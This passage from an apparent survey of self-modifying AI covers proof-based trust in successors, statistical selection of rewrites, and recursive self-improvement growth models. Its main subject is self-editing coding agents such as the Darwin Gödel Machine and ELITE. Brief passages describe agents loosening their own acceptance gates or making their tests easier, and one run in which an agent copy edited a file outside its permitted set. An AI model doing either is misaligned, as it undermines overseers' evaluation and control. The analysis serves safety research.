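The problem extends beyond buttons. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* presents a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each system in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves the next one sound, then all of the systems have only *nonstandard models*. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms of arithmetic, but besides the ordinary whole numbers it contains extra "numbers" larger than all of them. Roughly speaking, the agents have proved that someone presses the button on day n, but n is one of the extra numbers, so that day never comes. Their systems are consistent and still prove something false, which is why a Gödel machine needs more than consistent axioms.

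An agent would press the button if waiting made pressing it less valuable. If the value falls by a tenth each day, pressing the button is worth 1 today and 0.9 tomorrow, so an agent that compares values has no reason to wait. But an agent that discounts the future this way must also accept that a good world lasting a long but finite time is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

### Trusting a successor to be consistent

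Another reply asks for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a series that she and Paul Christiano developed, in which each system proves only that the next is consistent. System n consists of Peano arithmetic and one extra axiom:

if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then system n + 1 is consistent.

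ZFC is the set theory on which most of mathematics rests. For any particular n, system n can check by calculation that n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and so conclude that system n + 1 is consistent. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this check succeeds for every n, because it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. If it could prove that the check always succeeds, an argument like Löb's would show that the first system is inconsistent. All the systems are sound if ZFC is consistent.

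For some goals, it is enough for a successor's proof system to be consistent. Suppose a successor has proved that an action will never destroy the world, but the action would destroy it on day 40. If the world is computable, the successor's system could also prove that the world ends, by calculating the first 40 days, and would therefore be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, its proof that the world survives is correct.

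This works for any goal whose failure a finite calculation would reveal. One example is "someone presses the button before Friday", which Thursday's agent cannot leave to anyone else. The method does not cover "someone presses the button on some day", because no number of days without a press shows that nobody will ever press it. Many ordinary goals, such as finding a cure for a disease, would need a deadline before the method could cover them.

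The successors in this series lose some theorems, but Fallenstein shows that from some point on all the systems have the same strength by a standard measure. An agent that starts there can have any number of successors without the steady decline in strength that the simple workaround causes.

### Trusting a successor to be probably right

Requiring certainty that a rewrite is an improvement may be a mistake. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not prove that such agents would approve similar successors, but Demski and colleagues sketch results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, using several versions of updateless decision theory. Roughly, an agent following this theory acts on the policy it would have chosen before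 making its observations.

A small example shows why probabilities help. An agent has two possible rewrites and knows that exactly one works. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is the right one, so if it chooses now, it has a 60% chance of success. Its successor will be able to run a check that picks out the right rewrite 80% of the time, so leaving the choice to the successor raises the chance of success to 80%. To justify doing that, the agent only has to expect the successor to choose better than it would itself, which it can do without proof that the successor will be right.

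The 80% is the weak point, because it is the agent's own estimate. If the estimate is badly wrong, the agent will hand over control just as readily. A real program also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows, so its estimates may be inconsistent. Small risks also add up over many rewrites. If each one independently has a 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites unharmed is about 37%.

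### Picking the best of twenty rewrites

Nobody knows how to prove that a new set of instructions will make a language model better at fixing bugs, so a system has to try the instructions out. Today's self-editing agents typically choose rewrites by their benchmark scores.

Schmidhuber had also relied on testing before he proposed the Gödel machine. His *success-story algorithm* tracked a learner's reward over its whole life and undid any self-modification that was not followed by a lasting rise in the rate of reward. This record can be misleading, since reward may rise because the environment has become easier.

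Testing all the rewrites under the same conditions avoids that mistake but not the effects of chance. Suppose a system produces 20 rewrites, all of which would solve 50% of tasks in the long run. It tests each one on 100 freshly drawn tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies, on average, about 1.87 standard errors above the mean, which is about 9 points. So the apparent winner will score around 59%, though it is no better than the others. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores 60% or more is about 44%.

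The illusion grows with the number of rewrites and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Equally good rewrites | Lead of the best on 100 tasks each | On 400 tasks each | On 10,000 tasks each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |

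A system's best score so far can rise through luck alone. Suppose the system tests 20 new rewrites in each of ten rounds, scoring each rewrite on 100 tasks, and every rewrite has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best score so far will be about 59% after the first round and about 64% after the tenth. A graph of it would show fairly steady progress, although the system has not improved.

The remedy is to test the winner again on new tasks, where its expected score is 50%. The second score is unbiased as long as the system does not use it to choose among several winners.

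A high score is also stronger evidence of improvement when the rewrites really differ more. If their true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top scorer will get about 63% and its true rate will be about 57%, so half of the apparent gain is real. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, the top scorer will still get nearly 60%, but its true rate will be about 50.4%. Testing therefore finds large improvements much more easily than small ones, which is a problem for a system that has already made the large improvements and has only small ones left to find.

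Tests are also bad at finding rare faults. If a rewrite fails disastrously on one task in 1,000, a test on 100 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A proof would cover the rare cases too, if its axioms were true.

### When rewrites outgrow the evidence

So far the tasks have been new each time. If a system keeps testing rewrites on the same tasks, it may find rewrites that suit those tasks in particular, and at the extreme it could store the answers. This danger depends on how flexible the rewrites can make the system.

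Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this problem the *utility–learning tension* in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A rewrite can raise the utility an agent measures on limited evidence while weakening the conditions that let the agent learn from evidence at all.

They measure flexibility by the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a set of rules can label "yes" or "no" in every possible combination. For example, rules that cut a line at one place and label one side "yes" and the other "no" can label two points in all four ways. They cannot label three points "yes, no, yes", so their VC dimension is 2. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent labels points by whether a polynomial is positive or negative, and it can raise the polynomial's degree, which adds one to the VC dimension each time.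 At degree 99, a polynomial can fit any labels on 100 points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the agent has learned anything.

Wang and colleagues call a set of rules learnable if some number of examples is enough to find a rule close to the best in the set. That number may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on where the examples come from. They prove that the rules a self-modifying agent can reach are learnable if and only if all of them taken together have a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension for each version of the agent is not enough, because each version might contain a single rule, with a VC dimension of 0, while the agent could eventually reach every rule there is. Changing only the learning algorithm doesn't affect whether the condition holds, but raising the degree of a polynomial model without limit makes it fail.

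The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. An agent that chooses its own experiences or lives in a changing world does not meet this assumption, and Wang and colleagues say it would need additional methods. The theorem also considers one kind of edit at a time and ignores computing time.

The proof that an agent will destroy its ability to learn needs stronger assumptions. A rewrite that adds flexibility without worsening the fit must always be available, and the agent's utility function must include a direct bonus for flexibility, which few designers would add. Without that bonus, an agent may still cross the limit if nothing stops it, but the proof does not show that it will.

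The agent also loses less than it may seem to. A learner that prefers simple polynomials unless the data strongly favour complicated ones can still learn any particular polynomial rule from enough examples, but it can't know in advance how many would be enough for all of them. And no real computer has an infinite VC dimension. About 2 to the power of eight million programs fit into one megabyte, so their VC dimension is at most about eight million. Such an agent meets the condition, but the guarantee is useless to it unless it has millions of examples. In practice, what matters is how flexible the agent can become relative to the amount of data it has.

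### A rule with two gates

Wang and colleagues propose a policy called Two-Gate for deciding which rewrites to accept. The first gate requires every rule that the rewrite makes available to belong to a set fixed before anyone looks at the validation data (examples set aside for testing). The gate also caps the set's VC dimension to limit flexibility, and the cap can be higher when there is more training data.

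The second gate requires the measured error to fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every rule in the set is within ε of its true error. If so, the old version's measured error may be up to ε too high and the new version's up to ε too low, so as much as 2ε of the fall could be luck. The true error must still fall by at least τ with each accepted rewrite, which limits the number of rewrites. If the true error starts at 50%, the lowest possible error is 30% and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most ten.

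An agent that follows this rule can reuse the same validation data repeatedly, because ε covers every rule in the set at once. But the agent has to be extremely cautious. For the 20 rewrites and the original version, each tested on 100 tasks, a standard bound gives an ε of about 18 points at 95% confidence. The agent would then reject any measured gain below about 37 points plus τ. It would reject the lucky 9-point gain, but it would usually also reject a real improvement of 20 points. With 10,000 tasks, the threshold falls below 4 points plus τ.

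The first gate is hard to build for a coding agent because it requires a useful cap on the combined effect of all the agent's possible edits. Edits to its tools, memory and code may each look harmless but together exceed the cap. The gates also need protection from the agent, which may be able to raise its measured utility by loosening them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside or requiring every change to them to preserve the cap, but do not claim to have solved the problem. Nothing in the square-root program protected its halving rule either.

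*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the utility–learning result to safety training. It treats human feedback, written principles and *red-teaming* (attempts to provoke bad behaviour) as signals an agent learns from. If the agent can edit itself to become flexible without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations. A flexible enough agent could obey 1,000 corrections exactly and still do anything in the cases they don't cover. The result only removes the guarantee that corrections will carry over. It doesn't predict that they will fail, and large neural networks often do well on new cases without such a guarantee.

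## Which parts of themselves do today's self-editing AI systems change?

Most of today's self-editing coding agents edit their scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code around a language model, but not the model's weights (its trained numbers). The best-known example comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the Gödel machine's proof requirement with coding benchmarks, sets of programming tasks with automatic tests.

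### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts from one simple agent, a Python program that calls a language model and has two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views, creates or overwrites whole files. An archive holds this agent and the later ones. Each round has four steps:

1. An outer program picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
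2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It suggests one general improvement, worded like a request to a software engineer, and the parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
3. The resulting child attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the outer program discards it.

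The chance of becoming a parent follows a formula. An agent that solves a share a of its tasks and has n working children gets the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the program picks it almost as often.

An agent's score affects how often it becomes a parent, but not whether it stays in the archive. Two agents that scored lower than their parents were among the ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks. Every child must still be able to edit code, just as the players of Nomic needed a working way to make the next change.

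### How much did self-editing add?

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench Verified (500 real problems from Python projects) and Polyglot (225 exercises in six programming languages). The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks it was given, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. On a 50-task sample of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all 225 Polyglot tasks it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%, as expected when the system chose the best agent by its score on the sample.

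Many of the edits added sensible tools that let the agents view part of a file, replace a few words without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts and have a model choose among them. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the starting agent simple, so the gain partly reflects how much that agent lacked.

In one test with part of the loop removed, the starting agent wrote every edit, however good its descendants became. This version reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on Polyglot. On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained therefore came with a fixed editor, and letting the editor change added the other 11.

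Removing the archive hurt performance more. When every edit had to start from the latest working agent, scores barely improved, reaching 23.0% and 14.0%. Always starting from the best agent gave 39.7% and 30.0%. SICA, a similar system, works in roughly this way, selecting its best agent to write the next edit, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

The 11-point difference should be interpreted with some caution. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. Zhang and colleagues measured the spread between runs only on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out that comparing an evolving editor with a frozen one tests the value of letting the loop adapt, not whether later editors are better at editing. Testing that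 would require giving an early editor and a late one the same code to improve.

In the full system, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every edit. This difference is only suggestive, because the editors in the two versions were working on different parents.

The evidence is mixed on whether the improvements carry over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues ran the best SWE-bench agent on a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the starting agent solved 19.0% on that model. The best Polyglot agent solved 36.8% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent solved 35.6%. The Polyglot gain was about three tasks, though Zhang and colleagues present both results as signs of generality.

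Flaws in the benchmark also weaken the SWE-bench figures. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about one in six of all 500 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September, in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

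Bad tests lower every agent's score, so they affect comparisons between versions of the DGM less than they affect the 50.0% score. They could still mislead the search, because o1 had access to the hidden tests when it suggested improvements. Zhang and colleagues inspected the edits and found no sign that the agents had memorized answers.

### Choosing a parent by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at editing itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* disputes this, reporting that an agent with a higher benchmark score does not always have more potential for self-improvement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore rates an agent by the pooled results of its *clade*, the agent together with all its descendants.

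Suppose agent A solved 6 of 10 tasks, but its three children solved 6 of 30 between them. Agent B solved 4 of 10, and its three children solved 21 of 30. The DGM would choose A as a parent 2.7 times as often as B. The HGM pools each agent's results with its children's, which gives 12 out of 40 for A and 25 out of 40 for B. It will nearly always choose B, unless it is set to explore very widely.

The HGM still chooses which agent to edit partly by chance, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mendel Gödel Machine*. It draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near the success rate of the agent's clade, then edits the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wider for clades with few results, so a new agent has a fair chance of a high number.

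The HGM also assigns tests one at a time, whereas the DGM gives each child agent a batch. The HGM creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power such as 0.6, is at least the number of agents. With that power, it can have about 24 agents after 200 tests and about 55 after 800.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* includes a theorem linking this rule to the original Gödel machine. Under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of each clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions about which rewrites to accept. The HGM can only estimate that value from a limited number of tests.

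The clearest comparison of the two systems suggests that the new rule mainly saves time. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compares the DGM and the HGM from the same starting agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a separate benchmark built from larger projects. The starting agent solved 60.0%. Averaged over three runs each, the DGM reached 86.7% and the HGM 88.3%, a difference of one task. The HGM needed about 16 hours and the DGM about 43, but the HGM ran more jobs in parallel.

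### Who writes the edit, and from what evidence?

A child of the DGM inherits the code its parent used for editing, including any improvements to it, so part of the editing procedure evolves. The other parts, the request to o1 and the evidence o1 sees, stay the same.

*Hyperagents* (2026) makes this remaining part editable. The design keeps the DGM's archive but combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that writes the edits into one program that can edit all of itself. Adding another agent to improve the one that writes the edits would only move the fixed part up a level, as it did in the square-root program.

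A hyperagent can improve how it edits itself separately from how it performs its task, which should matter most outside coding. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its task also gets better at editing itself. That plausibly holds for programming, but it fails for tasks such as reviewing scientific papers, where improvement doesn't make an agent better at editing its own program.

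*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the main hyperagent experiments did not let agents change the tasks or the outer procedures for selecting and evaluating agents.

Hyperagents made modest gains in a later test. In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), they improved on their starting agent by a median of 5.42 percentage points on 166 coding tasks that were not used in the search. A rival method that predicts the effect of an edit before testing it gained 13.25 points. The rival method's developers ran the comparison, so it may understate how well hyperagents can perform.

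Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) chooses parents the way the HGM does, but changes what an agent sees before it edits itself. In the DGM and the HGM, the agent sees one failed task. The MGM sometimes shows an agent its attempts at two different tasks, so that it can look for a fault common to both. At other times, the MGM shows a failing agent how an agent from another branch of the archive handled the same task. The failing agent works out what the other did differently and adapts the idea instead of copying the code.

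A simple model shows why comparing failures could help. Suppose a task needs six abilities and the agent fails because one of them is faulty. An editor that has only this failure to work from and picks an ability at random will be right one time in six. Suppose the agent also fails a second task that shares only two of those abilities. If the same fault caused both failures, it must be in one of those two, so a random pick will be right half the time.

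Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming the comparison is sound. If the two failures had different causes, the comparison could direct the editor to abilities that already work. Their simulations don't show how often that happens, because the researchers manually set how much comparing helps.

The experiments are better evidence. On a 60-task Polyglot set, with 200 tests each, the HGM raised the starting agent's score from 50.8% to 77.9% and the MGM raised it to 93.2%. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3% and the MGM raised it to 78.3%. The agent that the MGM evolved on Polyglot also solved 26.7% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7% for the starting agent and 13.3% for the HGM's agent.

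It is less clear which comparison helped. On Polyglot, the MGM scored 79.7% with only the comparison across branches and 74.6% with only the comparison across tasks. The HGM, which makes neither comparison, scored 77.9%. Comparing across tasks therefore showed no benefit by itself, though the last two scores differ by only two tasks, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could do few independent runs.

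### Selecting without task scores

In all the systems described so far, most of the effort goes into testing. Ren, Schmidhuber and colleagues built one, ELITE ("Explore-then-Integrate"), that runs no benchmark tasks until the search is over.

In each of up to ten rounds, a language model reads the agent's code and lists seven limitations, with a remedy for each. Each remedy goes into a separate copy of the agent. Automatic checks then discard any copy that doesn't compile, can't load its tools or has changed files it was supposed to leave alone. Next, an integrating step searches the remaining copies for remedies that work well together and rewrites them into the original agent as a single change. The new version replaces the old one if it passes stricter checks, including short trial runs of its main functions.

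In one round, for instance, one copy became able to report whether a command had failed, and another could read very long output without timing out. The integrated version did both, and in a small test it returned all 100,000 lines of output with the correct failure code.

ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on the 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, close to the DGM's 86.7% and the HGM's 88.3%. A run of ELITE cost about $8, compared with $45 for the DGM and $30 for the HGM. With a weaker model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind the DGM, reaching 45.6% compared with 50.0%.

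The order reversed on benchmarks that none of the systems had used during the search. The starting agent solved 64.0% of the tasks on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. ELITE's agents solved 73.3% and 69.3%, while those of the DGM and the HGM stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of the starting agent's score. This fits the worry about repeatedly selecting agents on the same tasks.

Results from a variant of ELITE support the same conclusion. The variant tested the seven copies on 30 of the Pro tasks in every round and kept the highest scorer. In Ren and colleagues' only run of it, this raised the Pro score to 91.7% but lowered the Polyglot score to 62.0%.

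ELITE still has a standard for accepting changes, and the automatic checks that form part of it are essential. Without them, the final agents averaged 59.4% on Pro, 51.3% on Verified and 45.3% on Polyglot, all below the starting agent. But the checks are crude. In one run that Ren and colleagues examined, they rejected seven of 48 copies, six of them by mistake. They also don't detect whether a working agent has become worse, and two of the five versions accepted in that run later proved to score lower than the versions they replaced.

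The other part of the standard is a language model's assessment of the code. The model has to judge which remedies are worthwhile and which conflict. This may be why ELITE did worse with a weaker model.

### Editing the weights

By contrast, SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes the model's weights. Given new information, the model writes a *self-edit*, which can contain training examples and settings for the training run. For example, it might restate a passage as a list of facts and choose how strongly to train on them. An ordinary training procedure then updates the weights on those examples.

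A second loop teaches the model to write better self-edits. The updated model attempts some tasks, and its performance serves as the reward for the self-edit that produced it. Since the same weights answer questions and write self-edits, training can improve the model at both. In the DGM, the model stays fixed, so the system gets better at editing itself only through changes to the code around the model.

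But SEAL has much less freedom in what it can write. In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), SEAL limits self-edits to training data and training settings, and the update is applied by a fixed procedure that the model can't change.

### What stays fixed

In the table, "task code" means the scaffold that an agent uses to solve tasks. The selection rule determines which agent or self-edit the system builds on next, and the evaluation criterion is the standard it uses to judge them.

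| System | Task code | Editing procedure | Selection rule | Evaluation criterion | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Editable | Partly editable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Editable | Partly editable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Hyperagents (main experiments) | Editable | Editable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Editable | Partly editable | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
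| ELITE | Editable | Unclear | Fixed | Checks fixed, judgement of code unclear | Fixed |
| SEAL | Fixed | Partly editable | Fixed | Fixed | Editable |

"Partly editable" covers two situations. In the Darwin, Huxley and Mendel machines, an agent can change the code it uses to make edits, but the outer program controls what evidence the agent gets. In SEAL, training changes how the model writes self-edits but not how the training procedure applies them.

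The entries for ELITE depend on which agent makes the edits. Ren and colleagues describe each updated agent as a basis for further self-modification, but their account of the prompts refers to the agent from the start of the run. The procedure is fixed if that starting agent does all the editing and integrating. If the latest agent does it, changes to its scaffold could also change how it judges code, which would make part of the evaluation criterion editable.

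All six systems keep the selection rule fixed, and all except possibly ELITE keep the evaluation criterion fixed. Each changes either its scaffold or its weights, but not both. They differ most in how much of their editing procedure they can change. In Koch's terms, they make local and structural changes, but none clearly makes an evaluative change.

These systems keep the same standard for an entire run, which is longer than Koch's principle of local evaluative closure requires. A practical reason is that an agent could otherwise raise its score by making its own tests easier. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) makes the restriction explicit by fixing certain quantities before a run begins and preventing components at every level from changing them.

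The reasons for keeping the selection rule fixed are weaker. Zhang and colleagues say they left changes to it in the DGM for future work, not because they thought it had to stay fixed. The evaluation criteria can change too. Ren and colleagues cite the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which evolves its evaluation criteria along with its agents, though it still uses task results to guide the search.

"Fixed" in the table means that the designers put that part outside the files the agent may edit, though the agent may still be able to change it. In the run described above, the one copy that ELITE's checks rejected for good reason had changed a file outside the permitted set.

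### Which boundary makes it self-modification?

If the system is only the language model, none of the five scaffold-editing designs modifies itself, because the weights stay the same.

An individual agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't modify itself, even if its model and scaffold are counted as one system. The parent edits a copy of its code and stays in the archive unchanged, so only the lineage changes, meaning the line of agents from parent to child to grandchild. The lineage also depends on o1, which suggests every change. In the Polyglot runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered the agents while they wrote edits, and o3-mini powered them while they solved tasks. The lineage that modifies itself therefore has to include at least three models.

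The HGM can also be described as modifying itself if the whole lineage is treated as the system. This description fits hyperagents better, because their lineage contains more of its own editing procedure. In the MGM, an agent may edit itself using the experience of an agent from another branch, so the smallest system that fits the description is the whole archive. ELITE has a single lineage in which each accepted version replaces the last, which is closer to the everyday idea of one agent changing itself. But if the starting agent does all the editing, the system has to include that agent too.

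SEAL modifies itself if we count both the model and the program that trains it as the system. The model only produces text, and the program needs that text to train the model.

An agent modifies itself more literally if it makes the change while it is working. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such agent, Live-SWE-Agent, which develops its own tools as it runs. It then finishes a task with different tools from those it started with, without using a separate copy or archive.

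If we count the outer program, including its tests and selection rule, as part of the system, each of the six systems in the table modifies only part of itself. If we also count the researchers, the system can change its selection rule too. Researchers replaced the DGM's rule with the HGM's after finding that benchmark scores poorly predicted how well an agent's descendants would perform, much as the programmer who saw 1.732 corrected the constant.

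## Does improvement speed up when a system improves its own improver?

The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when its editor could evolve along with its agents, but that doesn't show that later gains came faster than earlier ones. In *recursive self-improvement*, each gain also improves the process that produces the next gain, but that process doesn't necessarily speed up.

Some people define recursive self-improvement to include a speed-up. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, note that some writers use the term for any feedback from a model's capabilities to its own improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for growth that needs no human help. Under the broadest definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening, and its speed is a separate question.

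### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that growth changes character when the product of optimization becomes the optimizer. For most of the history of life this did not happen. Natural selection produced animals such as cats, which did not redesign natural selection in turn. Each adaptation made others possible, so good designs accumulated faster and faster, while the process that made them hardly changed. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual recombination, and pointed out that biologists use them to divide the history of life. Science is similar in his view, because each discovery leads to the next but today's scientists work with the same kind of brain as the first farmers.

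An AI that understood and could rewrite its whole design would have no such fixed optimizer. Yudkowsky thought that a weak AI of this kind would make no progress, like a chimpanzee asked to redesign its own brain, while a stronger one would use each improvement to find the next. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, he expected a capable process applied to itself to "flatline, or FOOM", where "foom" means a sudden, enormous rise. He thought progress at close to a human pace was very unlikely.

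The obvious objection is that each improvement may be much harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and that the later steps towards human intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the earlier ones. This is a single case, and it concerns blind selection acting on brains rather than engineers improving software. He admitted that he was reasoning by analogy. The argument gives good reason to think that a system's ability to improve its own improver matters, but little reason to expect any particular speed.

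### A growth equation

A simple equation separates the two issues. Let I be a system's capability, and suppose that

dI/dt = k·I^p.

The left side is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the general pace, and p measures the returns to capability. When p is 0, the improver never gets better at improving, so I rises in a straight line. When p is 0.5, a system four times as capable improves twice as fast. It improves four times as fast when p is 1, and eight times as fast when p is 1.5.

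The table starts each system at I = 1 with k = 0.1.

| p | I at time 10 | I at time 19 | I at time 20 | Time for the first doubling, then the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2.9 | 3 | 10, then 20 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 | 8.3, then 11.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.9, then 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | No finite value | 5.9, then 4.1 |

With p = 0.5, closing the loop raises capability to 4 instead of 3, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. Doublings get quicker only if p is above 1. With p = 1.5, each takes about 71% as long as the last, and infinitely many fit into 20 units of time.

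This equation gives some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that the process will either flatline or explode, because steady exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1. But the prediction leaves out many cases. With p = 0.5, capability reaches 36 by time 100, which is neither a flat line nor an explosion. With p = 0.9, it reaches 6.2 by time 20, and someone with noisy measurements could easily mistake that for exponential growth.

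*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains how economists arrive at a value for p. They start from a standard equation for research,

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β),

where A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because the easy ideas go first. If human researchers do all the work and their number stays fixed, p is 1 − β, which is always below 1. If AI systems do the research, the amount of labour is the available compute multiplied by A, so a gain in efficiency also adds researchers. With compute fixed, p becomes 1 + λ − β.

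Closing the loop therefore adds λ to the exponent p, and successive doublings get quicker only if λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.5. If β is 0.8, closing the loop raises p from 0.2 to 0.7, and growth stays slower than exponential. If β is 0.3, p rises from 0.7 to 1.2, and growth becomes faster than exponential.

We can't infer p from the pace of progress at one moment, because the pace also depends on k. With p = 0.5 and k = 0.2, capability reaches 9 at time 20, ahead of the exponential case in the table. With p = 1.5 and k = 0.01, it has only risen from 1 to 1.23 by then, though under the equation it reaches infinity at time 200. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of small improvements compound from one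 development cycle to the next. A system can pass that threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and it can progress rapidly without ever passing it.

### What a single exponent hides

The equation assumes that every gain feeds back at once, but a company has to train a model before the model can help build its successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can't become infinite at any finite time, however high p is. If p is 1.5 and the system can apply its gains only once every 5 units of time, capability is 8.8 at time 20 and 72 at time 30. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the first step multiplies capability by 1.5 and the sixth by 3.3.

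Infinitely many improvements could fit into a finite time only if the time each one took shrank towards zero fast enough. In an example that goes back to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, with infinitely many doublings completed within four years. Training runs and chip production are unlikely to keep getting shorter in this way. An explosion of this kind would probably end when the improvement cycle could get no shorter, though capability might increase greatly before then.

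The equation also has no separate term for anything but capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists other inputs to AI research: human researchers, data, and compute for training, experiments and running the AI researchers. If research can't proceed without one of these inputs and that input grows slowly, p falls as the rest outgrow it.

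Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has already met a mild form of this problem. As Claude wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a project needs 50 days of writing code and 50 days of review. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. Making it a hundred times as fast saves only another four and a half days. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while, then stalls until AI speeds up the slow part too.

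Compute may also limit progress because some better algorithms help only on large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T)·T, where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A above 10 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. A more capable AI can earn more money to buy compute, though, which adds a second and probably slower feedback loop.

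A last difficulty is that I is a single number, and whether its growth speeds up depends on the scale used to measure it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, if I grows with p = 1, the logarithm of I grows with p = 0. Only a vertical wall, where I becomes infinite in a finite time, remains on every scale without an upper limit.

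There may also be more than one kind of capability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI systems could get better faster and faster at making training cheaper, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, and still improve slowly at work that is hard to check.

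### Does self-revision run out of room?

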